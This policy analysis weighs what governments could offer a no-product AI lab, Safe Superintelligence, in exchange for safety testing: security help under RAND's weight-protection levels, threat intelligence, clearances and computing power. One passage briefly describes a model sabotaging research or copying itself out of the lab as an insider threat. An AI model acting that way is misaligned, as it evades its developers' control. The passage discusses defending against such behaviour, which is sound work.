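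A private evaluator has other advantages for SSI. The lab can choose a firm that studies the questions it worries about, such as whether a system does what its makers intend. It can sign an enforceable contract with the firm that provides for damages if information leaks. The firm is also not subject to the Freedom of Information Act and doesn't have to brief a taskforce of agencies.

The public gets less from evaluators that AI companies choose themselves. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or dismiss them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they picked. A lab that publishes nothing could dismiss its evaluator without anyone outside finding out.

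Private firms mostly can't supply classified knowledge, so that is the main thing CAISI adds for a lab that can afford to hire anyone. Federally funded research centres may be a middle way between private firms and government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute check the government's cyber assessments of AI models. They have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The proposal concerns Executive Order 14409, but such a centre might also test a no-product lab's models if the lab trusted it more than a government office.

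### Who controls what

The testing body can promise little beyond its own work. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI and government supercomputers (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The National Science Foundation runs a separate pilot that gives researchers computing power (FedScoop, *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). As industry's main point of contact in the government, CAISI can introduce a lab to these agencies, but it can't make commitments for them.

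| Inducement | Who controls it | Can the testing body promise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing and feedback | CAISSI; UK AISI | Yes, as far as its budget allows |
| Tests that use classified knowledge | Energy, War and Homeland Security departments; National Security Agency | Only if those agencies take part |
| Confidential test results | CAISSI, through NIST | Yes, for up to five years under a CRADA; longer needs the agency's approval |
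| Staff, equipment and patent licences | CAISSI, through NIST | Yes, under a CRADA |
| Research grants | UK AISI and its ministry | In Britain, yes; CAISSI can't pay a lab under a CRADA |
| Covered frontier model status | Director of the National Security Agency | No |
| Protection of model weights | Mainly security and intelligence agencies | Advice and standards only |
| Threat intelligence and clearances | Intelligence agencies and sponsoring departments | No |
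| Computing power | Energy Department; National Science Foundation | No |
| Energy supply and permits | Energy Department, other permitting bodies and utilities | No |
| Government contracts | The departments that buy | No |
| Lighter regulation | Congress, the White House and regulators | No |

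## Is help in protecting model weights enough to buy access?

Help against spies seems to be the best fit of anything a state could offer a lab with no products. SSI owns little besides its model weights and research ideas, and a thief can copy both. It plans to earn nothing until the end of its project, so a theft shortly before then could cost it the return on everything it had spent. A major intelligence service could also assign more people to stealing from SSI than SSI employs.

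### RAND's five security levels

Most writing on protecting model weights uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five groups by the people, time and money behind an attack, and sets out what a lab would need to stop each group. Each of the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, includes the measures of the levels below it.

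| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of the attack | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, frequent software updates |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
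| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

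An attack that SL4 security is meant to stop could involve about twice as many people as SSI employs, and one that SL5 is meant to stop could involve about 20 times as many. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount SL4-type attacks more than 100 times a year.

Some of the measures work even after an attacker gets in. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and at SL4 the lab's hardware limits how much data can leave storage. If the weights were 2 terabytes and the hardware let out 1 gigabyte a day, copying them out would take about five and a half years.

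The RAND researchers said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. They didn't say this about SL4, but they wanted an SL4 security team to have experience dealing with intelligence agencies. SSI could afford to hire former intelligence officers for that. Help that only a state can give therefore starts near the top of the scale, and a lab worried mainly about criminals and rival companies can do without it.

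Experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much the top security levels are worth. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, government help adds little.

SSI also has a security advantage over commercial developers because it has no customers. RAND assumes that a company has to keep its models online for customers, and says more research is needed before anyone can serve the public at SL5. SSI could disconnect its weights from the internet today and inconvenience only its own staff. Outsiders also can't query its models, so an attacker can't rebuild one by collecting its answers.

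### Research ideas are harder to guard

A limit on outgoing data doesn't protect an idea that a researcher can explain in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given result. A rival that stole two years' worth of these improvements could get the same result with an eighth of the computing power.

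The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who let something slip at a conference. The main defence is to divide the research into compartments, so that no single employee can give away all of it. At the fourth level, the lab also restricts foreign travel, has staff report relationships and screens them as they leave secure rooms. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments, and some staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at these two levels may be impossible without government help.

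This suits a large company better than a lab of 50 people, where a few probably need to know nearly everything. SSI would also have to split its secrets between Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. A state could do more to protect SSI's weights than its ideas, but the ideas are probably worth more until SSI's models catch up with the leading ones.

### Progress towards the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together AI labs, government specialists and data-centre companies, wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is mainly intended for a lab that is close to automating AI research and whose models are worth more inside the company than to customers. SSI fits that description better than a company with a popular chatbot.

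The draft calls for a research network with no outside connections. The computers that use the weights sit inside it in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and run only software that the lab has tested and signed. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. But a company can check the answers only against records it may lawfully see, so Thiergart and colleagues say that labs may need the government's involvement, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

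A state can't provide all the protection that model weights need, because AI chips need security features that their makers have to design in years ahead. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on another processor in the machine for some of their protection, and the threat models behind commercial chips leave out physical attacks. SSI may get more help with chip security from Nvidia, one of its investors, than from any government.

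Outsiders estimate that today's leading labs are far below SL5. Attack Surface AI's newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* places them at about SL3, and a forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. Even these estimates may be too high, because Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's scale doesn't allow at SL2 or above. Companies don't claim much more. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered state-sponsored hackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.

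SSI's position is unknown. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published policies, which generally cover weight security, and SSI was not among them.

### What the American government offers

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), announced its AI Security Center in 2023 and said that malicious foreign actors must not be able to steal America's AI capabilities, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*. But Defense Daily reported that the centre's purpose was to help national security systems and the defence industry. Its first guidance, in April 2024, was for defence contractors and owners of national security systems that use AI from outside suppliers, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. SSI can read this guidance without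 giving anything in return, but it builds its own models and isn't known to have any defence contracts.

Congress has since ordered guidance closer to what a lab needs. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, which became law on 18 December 2025, tells the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must cover the weak points of advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The director must publish it, in classified or unclassified form, but the section sets no deadline. The director decides which companies receive it, and the section doesn't make testing a condition of receiving it.

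One clause lets the director, while developing the guidance, work with willing companies on "model safety and security" and provide computing resources for that work. The NSA and a lab could use it to strike a bargain that combines security help with testing, though neither has to.

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill in the US Congress that had not become law by January 2026, would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook". CongressDocket reports that the agency would have to consult prominent developers by interviewing them, reviewing documents and visiting their facilities. The bill would give the agency no enforcement powers, according to congress.wiki (2025).

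Executive Order 14409 adds little. It makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't assign any agency to help AI labs with this. It also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but a lab that refused to take part would still benefit whenever it installed the repaired software.

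### What Britain offers

Britain's Secure Innovation campaign is for young technology firms. Its online tool gives a firm a tailored action plan based on its answers to a few questions, according to the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5. In July 2025 the UK government added subsidised security reviews for up to 500 small and medium-sized firms, including AI firms.

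Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* sets out the current terms. A firm must be a registered and trading British business with fewer than 250 staff, in a sensitive field such as AI. It chooses an approved private reviewer, who visits the site and writes a report on subjects such as cyber security, staff culture and suppliers. The review costs £3,000, of which the firm pays £500. The firm also gets a £300 voucher towards a basic security certificate. The scheme doesn't pay for the improvements the reviewer recommends, and the reviewer doesn't try to break in.

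In return, the firm has to complete the review and a follow-up six months later. Selected officials at the business ministry, Innovate UK, the NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre can read the report, but nobody asks for access to the firm's models.

SSI is small enough to qualify, but its two offices are in America and Israel. A similar British lab might have trouble showing that it was "trading". The review could be very useful to a university spin-out with a dozen staff, but a lab with billions of dollars could easily afford to buy the same advice.

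### Would a state leave a lab exposed?

None of these schemes makes help conditional on testing, because a state wants a powerful model's weights to be safe whether or not it is allowed to test the model. Offering this help therefore gives a lab little extra reason to allow testing.

Suppose a government security team costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 3%. If the state counts a theft as a $5 billion loss, the team saves it an average of $100 million a year. The savings are the same if the lab refuses testing, so the state is still better off sending the team, and the lab can work this out too.

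Withholding the team would make sense only if the state thought a theft would cost less than $500 million, so a threat to withhold it is most believable for labs whose models would do the least harm if stolen. If a model could help a foreign army shut down power stations, testers would badly want to see it, but the state would also be least willing to leave it unprotected.

One reply is that if SSI got the team after refusing tests, other labs, such as OpenAI, might question why they still let testers in. In the example, though, withholding the team would be worthwhile only if it kept the state from losing tests worth at least $90 million a year. The US government spends only about $10 million a year on CAISI, which doesn't suggest that it values the tests so highly.

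A better reply is that the state has too few skilled people to help every lab. Suppose it has only one team, which would prevent $100 million in expected theft losses at a lab that refuses tests and $80 million at another that accepts them. Sending the team to the second lab adds only $20 million in expected losses, and the tests might well be worth that much. The state could announce in advance that it ranks labs by the access they give, and keep its word without leaving a team idle.

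Ranking works only if the shortage is real. If a government could easily hire a second team, labs won't believe it will stop at one. Ranking also fails when one lab is far ahead of the rest, because the difference in theft risk is then too large to ignore. Britain already rations its reviews, but first come, first served.

The state could also give guidance and warnings to every lab, since sharing them with one more costs almost nothing. Only labs that accept testing would get expensive help, such as helping to build secure rooms or spending weeks trying to steal the weights (one of RAND's SL4 measures). A lab that refused testing would be less safe, but it would still get the guidance and warnings.

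A state too worried to bargain could instead make security compulsory. A later RAND report on securing AI labs draws on the rules for nuclear, chemical and health-care companies, and finds that such rules need inspection and enforcement as well as requirements. Compulsory security would protect the weights but give testers no access, and it would leave the state with less to offer in exchange for access.

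### Testers as a way in

RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access that the organisation itself has approved. One of RAND's SL4 measures is "preventing third-party access", which, read literally, would keep government testers out. A lab that accepted help in reaching SL4 could then cite that advice to justify refusing tests.

Giving outsiders access to a model carries a security risk. Attack Surface AI describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Government testers may be more careful than that contractor, but giving them access would still give spies a few more people to target.

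SSI accepts the risk of showing outsiders its research when the reward is large enough. Nvidia saw some of that research before investing a reported $5 billion. Security help would be worth far less to SSI, so the state needs to make the testers' access much safer than an investor's.

### Testing on the lab's premises

The testers could go to the lab instead of receiving the model. They would work at the lab's terminals, under escort, and the lab would check their notes for technical secrets before they left. The weights would never leave the building, so a spy who broke into CAISSI's network would find test results but not the model.

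Visits like this are compatible even with SL5. The Task Force's draft lets only the most thoroughly vetted staff enter secure areas without an escort, which implies that others can enter with one. In RAND's version, everyone's access is supervised, so a tester would be watched about as closely as an employee.

However, the tests would be less flexible. Testers sometimes want to fine-tune a model (train it a little further) to see what other people could make it do. In the Task Force's design, fine-tuning happens inside a weight enclave, where only tested and signed software can run, so testers would have to submit their programs in advance. The lab would then learn what the tests were, and the testers couldn't easily try something new when a result surprised them.

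Classified tests are harder still, because officials can't take secret questions about weapons into an ordinary office. American intelligence agencies have building rules, known as ICD 705, for rooms that hold such material. The Task Force's draft adapts these rules for AI labs, but has the company's own security chief approve the building. If the government helped SSI build a room to the ICD 705 rules and approved it itself, the room could protect the weights and weapons experts could bring their questions in.

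Building the lab a secure room may be the best way to use security help as an inducement, because it makes testing less risky and gives the lab something it wants. The state could build the room in stages, with a test after each, so that the lab couldn't take the finished room and then refuse further tests.

### What security staff would learn

Someone protecting a model's weights needs to know where every copy is, who can open it and which computers are running what, while an evaluator needs only a way to give the model tasks. A government security team at SSI would therefore probably know when a large training run had begun and whether researchers were using the new model in their own work. Testing bodies currently have no way to find this out.

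The team might also be the first to notice a misbehaving model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, and say the defences against it largely overlap with those against foreign spies. Catching such a model is closer to Sutskever's worries than testing whether a model could help a terrorist. That is a reason for SSI to want the help for its own sake, and so a poor reason to accept tests in exchange.

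SSI may not want a government agency to know so much. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. The playbook bill would have the NSA plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government. A lab could reasonably wonder whether the people mapping its weaknesses might one day help to take it over. A lab that thinks this is likely enough would rather not have the help.

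The British reviews reduce this worry by using private reviewers and limiting who sees the report. But UK AISI isn't named among the recipients, so the testers learn nothing from the reviews. As a compromise, a lab and a state could agree that the security team will keep everything confidential except a few facts listed in advance. One such fact could be that the lab has finished a training run above a certain size, which would let the testing body know when to ask for access.

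## What are classified threat intelligence and security clearances worth to such a lab?

Threat intelligence is information about who attacks computer networks or steals secrets, how they do it and whom they may target next. It can be a simple list of internet addresses that hackers use, which a firm can block, or a report on a group's habits, such as approaching engineers with fake job offers. The most valuable kind is a warning of a threat to one particular firm, such as that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its employees.

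Private companies sell threat lists and reports, but a warning that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an employee is more likely to come from a government with sources inside that service. Such a warning will usually be secret, and officials can normally give the details only to people with a security clearance.

### How warnings reach AI companies now

American agencies publish some of their threat intelligence. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies were copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies told developers which signs to look for and suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspicious accounts. This advice is useful to OpenAI, but SSI has no customer accounts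 to watch.

AI companies also warn each other. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body he directs, runs a private channel where members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so SSI is outside this channel too.

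A rich lab can hire former intelligence officers. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI is reportedly recruiting from the CIA. Former officers can recognize an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but they stop receiving new classified information when they leave.

### The defence contractors' programme

The closest American model for sending secret warnings to companies is a voluntary programme for defence contractors, which began in 2012 under 32 CFR part 236. In 2024, the Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, opened it to many more companies (Department of Defense, 2024).

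A contractor applies online, the department checks that it is eligible, and the two sign a standard agreement. The department's Cyber Crime Center then sends the company threat reports, analyses hostile software and arranges meetings between its analysts and the company's. The company can report what it sees on its network, and the centre passes this on without naming the source. The company doesn't have to act on what it learns, and it pays for any work it chooses to do.

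To join, a company has to run a computer system that handles certain sensitive defence information. To receive the classified reports electronically, it also needs:

- a facility clearance, which lets the company as a whole handle secrets, at the Secret level or above
- approved storage for Secret material
- an account for the government's encryption equipment
- access to the department's secure voice and data systems

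SSI has no known defence contracts, so it probably couldn't get even the unclassified reports. The Department of Defense says it refers ineligible applicants to other agencies that share cyber information.

Taking part is cheap, at about $4,600 a year by the department's estimates. That covers $36 in staff time to apply, $1,089 to send in five reports, and $3,485 to send someone to four day-long meetings. Yet only about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 eligible contractors had joined when the department wrote the 2024 rule.

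Many contractors are small firms with nobody to read the reports, so low take-up doesn't prove they're useless. Ineligible firms also wanted to join, and made up 45% of applicants in 2022. SSI would probably get more out of the reports than a typical small contractor. Still, if eleven in twelve eligible companies haven't spent $4,600 a year on them, a state can hardly expect a lab to open its models in exchange.

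### The AI sharing centre

AI labs don't yet have a threat-sharing programme of their own. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Industries such as water, finance and health care already have similar centres, which collect reports of attacks from their members and pass them on. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director. CAISI, the testing body, would therefore help run something that labs might want.

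In February 2026 the centre was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official quoted in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no launch date, and the government doesn't appear to have announced one since. Andersen said that officials didn't want to copy what companies already had. Industry bodies are also concerned about duplication. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using existing centres soon after the plan came out, and Meserole argued in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution.

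Meanwhile, the government has put more visible effort into software flaws. The clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409 is now called Gold Eagle, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The clearinghouse won't tell SSI which of its researchers a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit.

Responsibility for AI threats is also unsettled. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an "AI threat fusion center" in July. By November the president had an AI task force, which discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). But CISA, whose official had been explaining plans for the AI-ISAC, was missing from public discussions about the task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously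 missing*).

Companies that share information also face legal uncertainty. A 2015 law protects them when they monitor their networks and exchange information about threats, but Congress has been extending it for short periods, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December. SSI would mostly receive information, so it could tolerate this uncertainty, but it would receive little from a centre whose members were afraid to report attacks.

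### How a company gets a clearance

A clearance is a government's decision that a person or company may see classified information up to a certain level. An American company can't apply for one just because it would be useful.

1. **Sponsorship.** A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, states that the company needs secrets for a particular piece of work.
2. **The company.** The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks that the company is organised under American law and based in the United States. Its most senior manager and its security officer need clearances themselves.
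3. **Ownership.** The company reports its foreign shareholders, lenders, directors and income. If a foreigner could influence it, the agency can demand safeguards, which range from a board resolution to putting the foreign owner's votes in the hands of cleared Americans.
4. **The employees.** Each person who needs secrets fills in a long questionnaire on subjects such as debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which investigators then check. Apart from rare, limited exceptions, only US citizens qualify.
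5. **Access.** Cleared employees see only the secrets that their work requires, and only in approved places.

A Secret clearance commonly takes a few months, and a Top Secret one often takes more than half a year. Agencies can move much faster when they want to. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances to brief them on a wave of attacks against their websites.

### What stands in SSI's way

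SSI lacks a sponsor for security clearances because it isn't known to do any government work. A testing agreement might solve this, because the federal rules for cleared companies treat an agreement that requires access to classified information as a kind of classified contract. If the American testing body wanted to test a model with classified questions and needed SSI's engineers in the room, an agency could plausibly sponsor them. The Department of Homeland Security can also sponsor people at companies that run critical infrastructure, even without a contract, but it would have to decide that SSI qualifies as one.

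A government can therefore tie a clearance to testing more easily than it can tie help with protecting model weights. It would grant the clearance because of the tests, and withholding it from an uncooperative lab would not leave the lab's weights unguarded.

Citizenship could be a bigger problem. The press usually describes Sutskever, who runs SSI, as Israeli-Canadian. If he isn't also an American citizen, SSI might have to do its secret work through a separate company with an American head. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so SSI might not be able to assign the people who know its models best to that work. Under the defence contractors' programme, SSI's Tel Aviv office would need special permission to use even unclassified government reports on its own network.

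Foreign investors are a smaller obstacle, because the agency has standard safeguards for them. But SSI's investors would have to disclose who is behind their funds, and some might have to accept limits on their influence.

The easiest arrangement would be for the government to clear two or three SSI employees to read classified intelligence in a federal building. SSI would then need no secure room of its own, and the employees would need to spend only an occasional afternoon there.

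### What developers have asked for

Anthropic made the clearest public request. In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to:

- set up classified and unclassified channels through which American labs and intelligence agencies could share threat intelligence
- have AI companies and the agencies, including those of close allies, track what adversaries can do
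- make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection
- speed up security clearances for people in the industry

Anthropic didn't offer testing in return, since it had already agreed to voluntary tests. In the same document, it asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and said developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

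When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. The results since then have been modest. The AI-ISAC still existed only as a memo seven months later, and although Congress has told the NSA to write security guidance for AI developers, there is no public sign of a faster route to clearances for their staff. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Some labs may have staff with clearances and receive secret briefings that nobody has announced.

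SSI would probably want different things than Anthropic did. Anthropic asked partly to exchange observations of foreigners misusing models, but SSI has no users to observe. It would have more use for intelligence about foreign progress in AI. Because SSI plans to hold back its work until it has built superintelligence, it would very much want to know how close a Chinese lab was to superintelligence.

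Intelligence about rivals' progress could be the most attractive secret a state can offer, but trading it for safety tests is risky. If officials told SSI that a rival was six months behind, SSI might cut its own safety work to stay ahead.

### What the information is worth

Official audits of American threat sharing are discouraging. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system lets agencies and companies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as suspicious internet addresses. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CISA had made little progress improving the quality of this information, partly because few participants contributed any. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, in part because a federal agency that had supplied many of them stopped doing so.

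Those audits cover bulk data, so they reveal little about the value of a personal warning. An invented example may help. Take the lab from earlier, which is worth $32 billion and would lose $6.4 billion if someone stole its research. Suppose that:

- foreign spies have a 5% chance of stealing the research in a given year
- the government learns about one such plan in 20
- a warning stops half of the thefts that the government learns about

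Warnings would then save the lab an average of $8 million a year (5% × 5% × 50% × $6.4 billion), slightly more than the $7.4 million access cost it in the same example.

But as with help protecting model weights, the government would probably warn the lab anyway. The lab doesn't always need cleared staff for this, because officials can tell it to check a particular account without explaining how they know. In those cases, a clearance only lets staff hear that explanation.

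A clearance lets officials tell managers why they should watch a colleague. Without that explanation, the managers may be slow to lock her out. If the explanation raised the share of thefts stopped from 50% to 60%, the clearance would be worth $1.6 million a year to the lab, well below the cost of classified access.

### The price of a clearance

Everyone who receives a clearance signs an agreement to keep the government's secrets. The American one, Standard Form 312, has no end date, so it still binds people after they leave the lab and lose their access. People who break it can go to prison. Those who see the most sensitive intelligence also agree to show the government anything they write that touches on it before they publish.

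Courts enforce these promises strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from the book, even though the government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information.

Review before publication can burden researchers even if their lab publishes nothing, because the requirement can still apply when they change jobs. Someone who learned at SSI how models can help design weapons might have to send her papers to officials for the rest of her career. Some good researchers would refuse a clearance for that reason.

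A company can leave the defence contractors' programme at any time, but it must still protect the information it received, and the Department of Defense can order it to return or destroy that information.

The government can also take a clearance away. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to one, and courts have mostly declined to review these decisions since. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also told them to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne a week later.

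SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. A lab that needed cleared staff to run its secure rooms would have more to lose, and might hesitate to criticise an administration or refuse a request unrelated to safety.

### Better tests or quieter staff?

Clearances can make testing more thorough. When weapons experts question a model in a classified setting, they may be able to tell uncleared developers little except that it gave dangerous answers. A cleared engineer could read the answers, notice that the testers had set the model up badly, and work out which part of its training caused the dangerous answers. This would be especially useful at SSI, where the models are unfinished and only the staff know their quirks.

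The same engineer couldn't publicly describe what she had seen. Outsiders have learned much about safety at AI companies from employees who spoke out. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. Even a company that agreed to this couldn't release its employees from their secrecy obligations to the government.

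Suppose a test shows that an SSI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and SSI does nothing about it. A researcher who learned this from the lab's own tests could resign and tell a newspaper, mainly at the risk of a lawsuit. If she learned it in a classified briefing, she would risk prison. She could still go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and agencies are not allowed to revoke her clearance for doing so, but the public might never hear about the problem.

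There doesn't seem to be any research on how clearances affect AI staff who want to speak out. Most worries at SSI, such as its safety research falling behind, would probably involve no government secrets, so a cleared employee would be as free as anyone else to talk about them. She might still keep quiet because she wasn't sure what counted as secret or because her next job depended on her clearance.

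A testing agreement could reduce this risk. The government could clear only the few people the tests require, and the lab could keep at least one senior safety researcher uncleared. The testers could also write an unclassified summary of each secret finding that the rest of the staff could read and quote.

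## Can a state offer computing power or energy that investors cannot?

A lab needs thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI model, and a great deal of electricity to run them. Rich investors can buy a lab as many chips as the makers will sell, but only governments can lease it federal land or approve its power lines.

### What Nvidia offered

SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. On 27 July it announced a partnership with Nvidia that included access to the chipmaker's newest systems, Vera Rubin. SSI said Nvidia's investment would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

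Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters, citing one person briefed on the deal, that Nvidia was buying $5 billion of shares. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, gave the amount only as "multiple billions of dollars".

SSI hasn't published how many chips it has or expects to get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a large AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of power, chips included. At that price, $5 billion would pay for about 100 megawatts, or roughly 45,000 of Nvidia's previous-generation Blackwell chips. SSI could have more chips at first if it rents them instead of building a data centre.

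Nvidia can make an offer like this more cheaply than a government can. According to Globes, SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, Nvidia would spend about $1.25 billion making them and would still own its shares in SSI. A government would have to pay Nvidia the full $5 billion to give SSI the same systems.

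It would also have to move fast. Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks.

### What Nvidia saw

Before investing in SSI, Nvidia looked at its research, which is much like what a testing body asks to do. But Nvidia was judging an investment, and it may also have wanted to learn what chips such research will need, since it says the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future platforms, using SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI".

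Nvidia gains if SSI grows quickly and buys more chips. It might walk away from research that looked dangerous enough to ruin the company, but it has little reason to look for dangers that would fall on other people. It also told the public only that the research it saw was worth backing.

Nvidia inspected SSI before buying shares, and its $5 billion paid for the shares. Testers don't want shares, so they could offer much less for a look inside the company.

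### Paying for tests with chips

In the earlier example, access cost the lab $7.4 million. If renting a leading chip costs $3 an hour, the state could cover that cost by lending the lab about 280 chips for a year. This would take about 5% of the 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI computer.

This looks affordable, but 280 chips might make little difference to SSI next to 45,000. SSI could also rent them itself for about 0.1% of the money it has raised, without letting any testers in, so offering chips to a lab this rich is much the same as offering cash.

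A state can still win access with cash if it offers enough. But if Sutskever put the risk of a leak at 1% instead of 0.1%, access would cost SSI $65 million, and the state would have to lend SSI nearly half of Isambard-AI for a year to cover that.

Private deals are also getting bigger. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up behind Tinker, has agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, according to NVIDIA, which also invested in it. That is about ten times the estimate above for SSI.

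| Offer | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's deal with SSI | About $5 billion, or perhaps 100 megawatts | SSI |
| Nvidia's deal with Thinking Machines Lab | At least 1 gigawatt | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Solstice, a planned computer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois | 100,000 Blackwell chips | Energy Department researchers and their partners |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 chips, about 5 megawatts | Mainly British researchers |
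| Dawn, Cambridge | About 1,000 chips when it opened | Mainly British researchers |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, United States | Shared time on many machines; Nvidia pledged $30 million at the start and Microsoft $20 million | American researchers, and small firms with federal research grants |

### The national laboratories

Solstice, part of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, is the only public machine in the table large enough to matter to SSI. But many research groups will share it, so SSI could expect only a small part of its capacity.

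The usual terms on the department's computers wouldn't suit SSI either. Outside users generally get free computing time only if they plan to publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results secret can still apply, but must pay the full cost. SSI has published nothing so far, so it would probably have to pay. It would also be running its most secret research on a machine that other people use and government staff maintain.

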